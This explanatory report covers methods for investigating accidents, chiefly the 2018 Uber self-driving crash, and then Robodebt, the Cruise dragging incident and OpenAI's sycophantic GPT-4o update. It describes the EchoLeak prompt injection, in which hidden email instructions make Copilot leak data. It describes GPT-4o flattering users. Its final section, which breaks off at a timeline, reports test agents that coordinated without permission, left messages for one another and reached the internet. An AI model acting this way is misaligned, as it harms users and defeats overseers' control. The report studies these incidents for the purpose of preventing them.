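Richards, Benn and Zilka sorted incidents by who was harmed rather than by organisational cause, and two of them checked each other's labels. They argue that the AIID is more useful for studying how institutions react to harm than for learning why systems fail. This is a sensible use of the data, because the articles contain little about companies' decisions.

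They mention one exception, a 2022 study by Macrae of the fatal 2018 Uber crash. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including structural and organisational ones, but could draw on public reports by official investigators as well as press coverage.

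## Tracing one accident to its organisational causes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for twenty months. It had the car's sensor data, video of the operator behind the wheel, records of what the operator's phone was streaming, and interviews with Uber staff, so it could test explanations that a researcher coding press articles has to take on trust. The resulting report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces the failure from the software to the company and the state.

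### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects Herzberg outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detects her; the software treats her as stationary |
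| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | The software predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Same two predictions |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She is partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | She is fully in the car's path; a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow gently |
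| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that Herzberg was crossing. Uber also had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately added the one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't tell the operator that it was waiting. When the second was up, braking within Uber's limit could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had designed the software to slow the car gently in that situation rather than brake as hard as it could.

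The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking. This was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but a British test with a crash dummy supported it.

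The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It also listed three contributing factors at Uber, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

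Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's video. Arizona didn't ask companies to apply before testing a car with a person inside.

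"Safety culture" is a weaker explanation for the crash than the specific gaps in Uber's safety practices. The NTSB defines safety culture as the shared values, attitudes and competencies behind an organisation's approach to safety. Its reasoning is close to circular, because it infers that Uber's culture was inadequate from the missing plan, the unwatched video and similar gaps, then presents that culture as their cause. Some of its evidence also had no bearing on the crash, such as Uber's frequent failure to carry out its own drug tests, since the investigation ruled out impairment of the operator. The missing safety manager and the unwatched video are better candidates for structural causes, because a company can change each of them and see whether the rate of incidents falls.

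As with the arrest of Robert Williams, the AIID's fields cover only part of what happened. They can record the date, Uber as developer and deployer, Herzberg as the person harmed, and a technical failure such as misclassification, but not the fact that the video went unwatched.

### Four methods for working back from an accident

The NTSB's reasoning resembles several procedures that accident researchers have developed since the 1980s. These procedures differ in what the analyst starts with, how far back the analysis goes and what counts as a cause.

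| Method | Starting material | Usual stopping point | Idea of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason's latent conditions | The event and the defences that should have stopped it | Management decisions | Weaknesses in several defences that line up |
| HFACS | Findings from a completed investigation | The top of the organisation | Failures at four levels, each affecting the one below |
| AcciMap | Events, and decisions by everyone from operators to governments | Government policy | Ordinary decisions that combine badly |
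| STAMP and CAST | The hazard and a map of who controls what | The boundary the analyst draws around the system | Inadequate control, even if nothing breaks |

The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are errors and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with a system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers create, often years earlier, and that do no visible harm until something else goes wrong. An investigator lists the defences that should have prevented the harm and asks why each was missing or weak. At Tempe, the operator's phone use was an active failure. The latent conditions included the disabled Volvo brakes, the pause in Uber's software and the unwatched video.

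The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which comes from aviation, turns Reason's idea into a coding scheme. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, summarise its four levels, and the Tempe findings fit them easily:

- **Unsafe acts:** the operator watched a show, against company policy.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts:** the operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had probably grown complacent.
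- **Unsafe supervision:** supervisors seldom reviewed the video and sent operators out alone.
- **Organisational influences:** Uber had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

Standard codes let researchers compare many accidents to find recurring patterns. But they don't record how one finding led to another. The original scheme also has no category for Arizona's lack of oversight, though some later versions add a level for outside influences.

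Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, designed the AcciMap to show those connections. The analyst draws a diagram with six levels: government, regulators, company management, operational management, the actions of people and machines, and the physical surroundings. The analyst then places each event or decision on its level and draws arrows to whatever it helped cause. The diagram includes sensible decisions as well as mistakes, because Rasmussen thought pressure to save money and effort pushes everyone towards the limits of safety, while each person sees only a small part of the effect.

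On an AcciMap of the Tempe crash, the top level would include Arizona's policy of attracting test programmes. According to FutureLearn, an online course provider, the governor announced in December 2016 that Arizona welcomed Uber's cars "with open arms and wide open roads". The bottom level would include the median strip from which Herzberg crossed. Its decorative brick pattern looked like a footpath, but signs beside it told pedestrians to use a crosswalk 380 feet away. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

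Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects the idea that an accident needs a chain of failures. In her model, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), accidents happen when nobody and nothing keeps a system within safe limits. Every controller, whether a person, a program or an agency, acts on a picture of the thing it controls and needs feedback to keep that picture accurate. The matching investigation method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), has five steps:

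1. Define the system, the hazard and the limits that should have prevented the loss, and describe events without assigning blame.
2. Map who controls whom, with which instructions and what feedback.
3. Find out what each controller did or failed to do, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for problems that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual change.
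5. Recommend improvements and a way to check that they work.

A short version of the third step for Tempe might look like this. The beliefs it attributes to people and agencies are inferences, since the investigation mainly recorded what they did.

| Controller | Feedback it had | Likely mistaken belief | Missing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's software | Radar, lidar and cameras | The object was stationary or moving along the next lane | Early braking |
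| Operator | A clear view of the road, but no alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact | The car could cope alone | Taking over |
| Uber's supervisors | Video they seldom watched | Operators were paying attention | Regular checks |
| Arizona | No application or safety plan | A person in the car was enough | Review before testing |

STAMP fits the crash particularly well in one respect, because the car recorded no sensor or system fault. The software paused and then slowed gently because Uber had designed it to, so an investigator looking for a broken part would not have found one. Reason's latent conditions can also include a bad design, so the methods differ partly in emphasis, but CAST makes it harder to overlook a control that nobody put in place.

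How far a CAST analysis goes depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter, defines an AI system as technical components, people and institutions together. An analyst who adopts that definition has to include the regulator from the start.

### Macrae's 24 sources of risk

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) examined Uber's organisation in more depth than the NTSB had. Macrae read 48 public documents, labelled every factor that seemed relevant, and repeatedly compared and merged the labels until they accounted for all the failures described. This produced 24 patterns in five groups.

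| Group | Patterns | Example from Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 4 | New software could reach public roads without passing a defined set of track tests |
| Organisational | 5 | No system for managing safety |
| Technological | 5 | Reclassifying an object erased its history |
| Epistemic, meaning what people knew | 5 | Serious near misses reportedly waited days for review |
| Cultural | 5 | Managers reportedly discouraged staff from raising concerns |

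Macrae uses "structural" to describe how parts of a system interact. Lasting conditions such as incentives and staffing levels mostly belong in the organisational and cultural groups.

Of the 48 documents, 18 came from the NTSB, seven came from Uber or its reviewers, and 23 were press articles. Macrae could say so much about causes because they included the official investigation file and articles based on company insiders and leaked emails. The number of documents doesn't explain it, since *From Incidents to Insights* reports that a single AIID incident can have as many as 58 reports attached.

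The press articles supply most of the evidence about commercial pressure. Uber reportedly aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018, and the unit's leaders feared that a new chief executive would close it. In November 2017 managers reportedly issued targets that allowed one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later the unit removed some emergency braking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of engineers anxious to impress the chief executive matches this account. Uber's explanation was that sudden braking could surprise other drivers. Both explanations may be true, because fewer false alarms also make the ride smoother, and we can't tell from the timing alone which reason mattered more.

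Macrae calls the framework provisional because it comes from a single case. The paper also mentions no second coder, so it is unclear whether another analyst would have found the same 24 patterns.

### One path from a decision to the crash

A list of 24 patterns doesn't show how any of them led to Herzberg's death. The best-documented path starts with a decision about staffing:

1. In September and October 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. It told the NTSB that this let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person.
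2. The remaining operator had to watch the road and log unusual events, with no colleague to spot a hazard or object to a phone.
3. Supervisors usually checked video only after someone had reported a possible offence. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, but an operator who is alone has no witness.
4. On the night of the crash, the operator streamed a show throughout the trip and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.
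5. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and gave no alarm for a second.
6. The operator looked up too late to brake.

The link between the third and fourth steps is the weakest, because nobody can be sure that a colleague would have stopped the operator from watching a phone. The NTSB thought a second person would have reminded the operator of their duties, which is plausible. Uber may have had better evidence, because it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, a period that covers both staffing arrangements. The published total isn't broken down by month, so it can't show whether violations became more common once operators worked alone.

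Uber had a choice about staffing, since Fortune (2019) reports that GM's Cruise used two operators. Its decision also affected every car in the fleet, as we would expect of a structural cause. Uber went back to two operators when it resumed testing in December 2018, but it also lowered the maximum speed to 25 mph, changed the software and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. We therefore can't determine the effect of the second operator from Uber's later safety record.

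The evidence for higher-level causes is weaker. Press reports that Macrae cites link the staffing cut to a push to accumulate autonomous miles, a figure that the industry and journalists watched closely. Uber later acknowledged that this measure could create "perverse incentives".

### Adapting the methods to AI agents

Ezell and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and email. They sort causes into three types:

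- **System factors** come from development: training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, or code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular use: an unclear task, a faulty or overly powerful tool, or misleading information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term doesn't imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

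An investigator starts with the cognitive error, which is closest to the harm, and looks for the contextual and system factors behind it. In a flaw known as EchoLeak, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to filter out the instructions or block the leak. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's, or it may have recognised the difference and followed the hidden commands anyway.

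To settle such questions, investigators need logs of all the agent's inputs and outputs, its written reasoning, and a record of changes to the system. These records can disappear quickly. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Written reasoning also needs checking, since it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Investigators at Tempe faced a similar problem with the operator, who said that the tablet had been the distraction, although the tablet's data contradicted this.

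The framework covers less of the organisation than HFACS does. Ezell and colleagues describe human factors methods as tracing causes back to organisational practices, but their own chain begins with system factors, and none of their three types covers staffing, deadlines or approval. Applied to Uber's car, the framework would identify the discarded tracking history and the one-second pause, but it has no obvious place for the lack of a safety manager.

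In one of their examples, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly. The framework would record the changes to training, but an HFACS analyst would also ask who approved the release and whether anyone had time to test the changes together. The change logs that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep would help, because an investigator could compare the date of each change with the release schedule.

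### Hindsight, stopping points and expectations

Investigators know how an accident ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the sequence was "predictable except for the exact time and place". Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. American drivers cover something like 100 million miles for each road death, so 560,000 miles without one was very little evidence of safety, though a manager might have found it reassuring.

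Evidence from before the event is the best protection against hindsight bias. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, so it knew about that hazard. According to Macrae, a manager reportedly advised colleagues days before the crash, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary". CAST also helps by making the analyst explain why each decision seemed reasonable at the time.

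An investigation of one crash also can't show how much the lack of a safety plan raises the risk, because other companies may have lacked one and never killed anyone. Data on less serious events would help. Macrae cites press reports that Uber's cars needed human intervention every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash, but it is hard to know how bad that was without comparable figures from competitors.

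Every investigation also has to stop somewhere, and the stopping point can look arbitrary. The NTSB criticised both Arizona and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, for failing to review companies' safety plans, but listed only Arizona's oversight as a contributing factor. It recorded that Uber wanted to run more cars, but didn't examine in its published analysis who set that goal or why. It is better to continue for as long as the evidence allows, and to state whether the analysis stopped for lack of evidence, authority or a possible remedy. The common rule of stopping at the last condition that somebody has the power to change is sensible for writing recommendations, but it can leave out commercial pressures that no single recipient controls.

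Analysts also tend to find the kinds of causes their method covers. The NTSB assessed Uber against the four standard components of a safety management system and found shortcomings in all four. Macrae deliberately drew on existing theories of organisational accidents when coding, and found organisational causes. These findings may well be correct, but if a method always leads to a finding of management failure, analysts can't use it to tell whether a company was badly run or unlucky.

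One remedy is for two analysts to work separately, or use different methods, and compare results. Analysts can also report which explanations they rejected, as the NTSB did when it ruled out fatigue, mechanical faults and lack of training. For organisational causes, an analyst could describe in advance what a well-run test programme would look like, then check whether Uber's fell short.

### The operator's responsibility

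Another objection is that structural explanations excuse individuals. The operator at Tempe knew that the company banned phones, but started the show about three minutes before the car reached public roads. Fading attention during the drive can't explain that choice, although 73 earlier trips may have made it feel safe.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors, makes the opposite complaint, that the NTSB names the operator's inattention as the probable cause even though it accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automation. The complaint has some force. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but according to the simulations, Volvo's brakes would also have prevented it in most cases. The evidence doesn't explain why the operator's inattention is the probable cause and the lack of Volvo's braking is part of the background.

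Explaining an operator's conduct doesn't excuse it, and different institutions can handle explanation and blame. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. A court can hold an operator responsible for watching television while an investigator asks why the company didn't notice. The investigator's question matters more for preventing further deaths. By February 2018 Uber had dismissed nine operators for breaking its phone policy and retrained another nine, but it was still sending operators out alone, and nobody routinely checked the video.

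## Finding evidence of incentives and pressure to release

Pressure is a cause of an accident only if someone would have decided differently without it. Nearly every company has deadlines and every government department has a budget, so an investigator learns little from finding one. Uber's targets for smoother rides, for example, may or may not have been the reason it removed some emergency braking.

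### Records that show a changed decision

The most useful records are pairs from before and after the pressure took effect. In the invented case of the shortened safety evaluation, neither the three-week plan nor the one-week plan would be remarkable alone, but an investigator with both would see a change that needs explaining.

| Record | What it can show | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
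| Savings, growth or revenue targets | Managers stood to gain from one outcome | Almost every organisation has targets |
| Budgets and staffing plans | The organisation cut checks to save money | The checks duplicated others |
| Successive release schedules | Testing shrank while the launch date stayed fixed | The tests had become faster |
| Test criteria and waivers | Managers released a product that had failed or skipped a test | The test was badly designed |
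| Written objections and replies | Decision-makers knew about a problem and went ahead | Staff raise similar objections to launches that go well |
| Successive drafts of a proposal | Someone removed a warning | The warning no longer applied |

Witnesses can explain the reasons for a change, but they forget things and have reputations to protect. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an Australian public inquiry, had so little direct evidence of what happened that its report quotes emails and briefing papers at length.

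The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are a good guide to the records an investigator would want. It recommended that officials document the assumptions behind savings estimates, attach any advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law, and record their reasons if they leave legal advice in draft. The equivalents at an AI company would be the forecasts behind a launch date, the safety team's assessment, and an explanation for any unfinished evaluation.

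### Robodebt: an inquiry that could compel evidence

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared tax records with welfare records to find people who might have received too much in benefits, then claimed the money back. The software was simple automation without machine learning. Its main flaw was income averaging, which took a person's earnings for a year, or for the period the employer reported, and divided them evenly across the fortnights in that period.

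Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other 13. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so this person appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The system would then calculate a debt that the person didn't owe. Australian law based entitlement on what people actually earned each fortnight, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

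Few investigators of automated systems have had powers like those of a royal commission. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified.

The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), begins with the coalition that won the 2013 election, which had put budget control and debt reduction second on its list of priorities. In that climate, staff at the Department of Human Services, which administered payments, proposed to check hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies automatically. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In a February 2015 minute, officials told ministers that the plan would need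 a change in the law and estimated that it would save A$1.2 billion.

By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that left out any mention of averaging and stated that the plan needed no legislation. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

The commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan no longer used averaging. Such a change could have given officials an honest reason for dropping the warning, but the commission compared the numbers and found little difference. The Cabinet proposal still involved 866,857 reviews and was still expected to yield A$1.1 billion.

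Documents rarely come closer than this to showing an incentive at work. The commission pointed out that changing the law would have meant altering people's entitlements retrospectively, which parliament and the public would have opposed. Checking every case by hand would have used up much of the savings. Officials avoided both problems by not mentioning averaging in the proposal.

The need for savings also affected the design. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year, choosing the likeliest overpayments and asking employers for details where necessary. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notifications a week. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, because the predicted savings depended on minimizing human contact. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had made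 contact, and the system averaged the income of those who didn't. By 27 January 2017 it had produced debts based on averaging for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

Officials then had several chances to stop. An appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them, and the department corrected those cases but kept using the method. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in draft that averaging was not permissible, but the advice was never finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised against it. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. According to the news agency AAP, the scheme was meant to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

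The savings target may not fully explain why ministers wanted the plan. The commissioner also criticised politicians of both main parties for hostile talk about welfare recipients. Ministers who believed such talk might have wanted a crackdown even with a budget surplus. The documents are better evidence of how officials protected the plan than of ministers' motives.

The commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, an agency that interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses. The agency's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. The agency cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the plan's development. It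 referred neither official to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence and a criminal court could not use their key admissions. Compelling people to talk may help investigators learn more about causes but make it harder to punish anyone.

Two officials' dishonesty can't explain why income averaging continued for four years. Lawyers, the Ombudsman and the tribunal all failed to stop it, so the royal commission's findings on budget rules and legal advice matter more for preventing a repeat than the officials' dishonesty does.

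### Cruise: two reports and the gap between them

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped briefly, then dragged her forward. Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM), hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the technology. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators, and this led the firm to examine Cruise's leadership too. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with California's utilities regulator and attached a redacted copy of Exponent's.

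Exponent thought that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian. It attributed the dragging to the software wrongly classifying the collision as a side impact. For less severe side impacts, the car was programmed to pull over rather than make an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error caused the software to reject that position. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It also said that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

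An investigator looking for pressure to release would next ask who had approved a rule that let the car move again after hitting something it had lost track of, and how thoroughly Cruise had tested that rule. But Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from its investigation, and Quinn Emanuel left safety processes to people with engineering expertise. Each limit is reasonable for the firm concerned, but together they meant that neither firm examined the release decision.

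GM had told investors that Cruise aimed to deliver its service "as soon as possible", with safety as "the gating metric". An outsider can't tell from this whether Cruise ever relaxed its safety criteria to expand. The internal criteria and the dates managers changed them would be much better evidence.

Quinn Emanuel did find a different kind of pressure, which was to protect Cruise's reputation. Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the human driver, at a time when Cruise wanted to expand in San Francisco. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Leaders became so intent on correcting the story that they told journalists and officials about the human driver's car but omitted the dragging. Staff had a link to the full video by 6:28 the next morning, but the company kept showing journalists a version that ended before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. This is decent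 evidence that concern about reputation changed a decision, but the decision was about what to disclose after the crash.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) records that Cruise also left the dragging out of its official one-day and ten-day crash reports and first described it in an update on 3 November. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had given a paralegal primary responsibility for these filings, with little oversight from the legal department. Anyone compiling a database from those two reports or early news coverage would have missed the worst part of the event.

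The law firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. But it did not interview the regulators, it couldn't make former staff talk, and its clients were Cruise and GM. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them.

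Federal prosecutors later announced, in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that the company had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and had agreed to pay US$500,000. This differs from the law firm's conclusion but doesn't flatly contradict it. The firm concentrated on meetings in which staff had tried to play the full video, whereas the charge concerned a written report, and companies sometimes admit a charge to avoid a trial. Still, the episode is a good reason to be cautious when an investigator working for a company reaches a favourable conclusion about its motives.

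The consent order could have filled part of the gap. It required Cruise to report every 90 days on its benchmarks for maintaining or expanding operations, any benchmarks that would require it to cut back, and its progress in meeting them. NHTSA could have compared those benchmarks with the growth of the fleet. But GM stopped funding the robotaxi business less than three months after the order, so the agency probably received few of these reports.

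### GPT-4o: a company's account of itself

OpenAI was the main investigator of its flattering GPT-4o update, and it chose the questions and decided which answers to publish. It began releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update had made the model more inclined to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company thought this signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

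OpenAI had mixed evidence before it launched the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No evaluation used to approve launches measured sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support their impression. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

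OpenAI's longer account is useful evidence, partly because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing admission. It documents a reservation that managers overrode and the measure they preferred to it. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, compared the longer account to a good postmortem of a service outage. OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, which suggests that they had not formally been grounds before.

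The account gives much weaker evidence of commercial pressure. User approval was a training signal and a test result, and it is presumably also good for business, but OpenAI did not explain whether revenue or growth affected the decision. To find out, an investigator could ask who approved the launch, how strongly the testers objected, whether anyone proposed a delay, and what OpenAI would have lost by delaying. Even without a deadline, a manager might have trusted a favourable user trial over a few people's impressions.

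### What a database entry can hold

The AIID's standard fields have room for only a small part of this evidence.

| Case | Investigator's powers | Best evidence of pressure | What the standard fields can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Could compel documents and testimony | A legal warning disappeared from the proposal while the savings hardly changed | A start date, government departments as deployers, welfare recipients as those harmed |
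| Cruise | Full access to company files, but no power to compel former staff | Executives' messages about press coverage | 2 October 2023, Cruise as developer and deployer, one injured pedestrian |
| GPT-4o | Company investigated itself | Managers launched despite testers' doubts | 25 April 2025, OpenAI as developer and deployer, ChatGPT users |

As with the Williams arrest and the Uber crash, the organisational causes could appear only in the attached articles. Editors would have to return to the Robodebt entry years after the first debts to add coverage of the royal commission. The GPT-4o update might count only as an issue, unless a source described a specific case of harm.

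### Lawsuits that allege shortened testing

Several people have accused OpenAI in court of cutting safety testing short to meet a launch date. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release GPT-4o before a Google announcement. Seven more lawsuits filed that November included similar claims.

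These claims concern the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the flattering update, so they can't explain the update. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the teenager's death, and no court seems to have decided whether the allegation about testing is true. The later lawsuits don't add much support for the allegation, since they may rely on the same sources as the first. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that some employees thought the company had rushed the tests, but a spokesperson denied that it had cut corners.

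The allegation is at least specific enough to check. If OpenAI had a written plan for several months of testing and then a revised plan for one week, a court could order it to produce both, along with the messages sent in between, though a settlement might prevent that. The Australian government settled a class action over Robodebt on the day the trial was due to start in November 2020, and the public didn't see much of the documentation until the royal commission.

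### Why inquiries can't measure the risk

An inquiry can show that pressure altered one decision, but not how often the same pressure does no harm, because hardly anybody investigates a release that went well. Governments also consider more than severity when choosing which disasters to investigate. Australia, for example, set up the Robodebt commission only after an election had brought the opposition to power.

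Suppose investigators examine ten disastrous releases and find that managers had shortened the testing in nine of them. This is weaker evidence against short tests than it looks, because the same finding could come from either of two hypothetical industries, each with 1,000 releases.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with shortened testing | 900 | 300 |
| Disasters among them | 9 | 9 |
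| Releases with full testing | 100 | 700 |
| Disasters among them | 1 | 1 |
| Disaster rate with shortened testing | 1% | 3% |
| Disaster rate with full testing | 1% | 0.14% |

Shortened testing could precede nine out of ten disasters in each of two industries for different reasons. In industry A, it makes no difference to the risk, but nearly everyone does it. In industry B, a release with shortened testing is 21 times as likely to end in disaster as one with full testing. An investigator who sees only the ten disasters can't tell which industry they came from.

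Large document searches make this worse. Somebody who reads 205,000 company documents will probably find a complaint about a deadline, whether or not the deadline mattered. A similar search at a company that had no accident would show how common such complaints are, but few companies would volunteer to be searched.

The comparison of Robodebt drafts largely avoids this problem because it shows that a particular warning disappeared from a particular proposal. But it can't show how many other budget proposals caused no harm despite losing a warning before they reached Cabinet.

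### Information orders and expert opinion

A regulator can reduce the selection problem by questioning companies before a disaster draws attention to one of them. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It used its section 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release.

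The answers could be valuable because the FTC asked every company the same questions. If one company had delayed a chatbot after a bad test and another had released a similar product on schedule, the FTC could compare what happened next. However, seven companies are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and the FTC chose them because of concerns about children and teenagers. It does not seem to have published any findings from the orders yet. An earlier study of social media and video streaming companies under the same power lasted from December 2020 to September 2024.

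Expert opinion is quicker to collect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' reasoning. One of the 24 risks it covered was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

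The experts gave competition an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest on the list. They estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than US$100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards in place, their estimate fell to between 5% and 10%.

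Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The confidence interval reflects uncertainty about the panel's average, and a panel can agree closely and still be wrong. The question covered rivalry between states as well as companies, so the answers don't show how much a shortened evaluation raises the risk of a particular release. The experts have presumably read about many of the same disasters as everyone else, so their estimates may share the inquiries' bias towards cases in which pressure ended badly.

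## Investigating incidents inside AI developers and evaluators

An AI developer can investigate its own incidents sooner than any commission could, because it already has the logs and employs the witnesses, but it also decides which questions to ask. The best-documented example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated with one another, without permission, to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated, as did researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Both investigations, published on 26 August, explain the agents' behaviour in great detail but cover few of the decisions people made.

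### Three months of warnings

The technical report by OpenAI contains enough dates to reconstruct what the company saw and did before it understood what had happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents first write a file of their own to a shared internal service | None recorded |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message there for other agents | None recorded |
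| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
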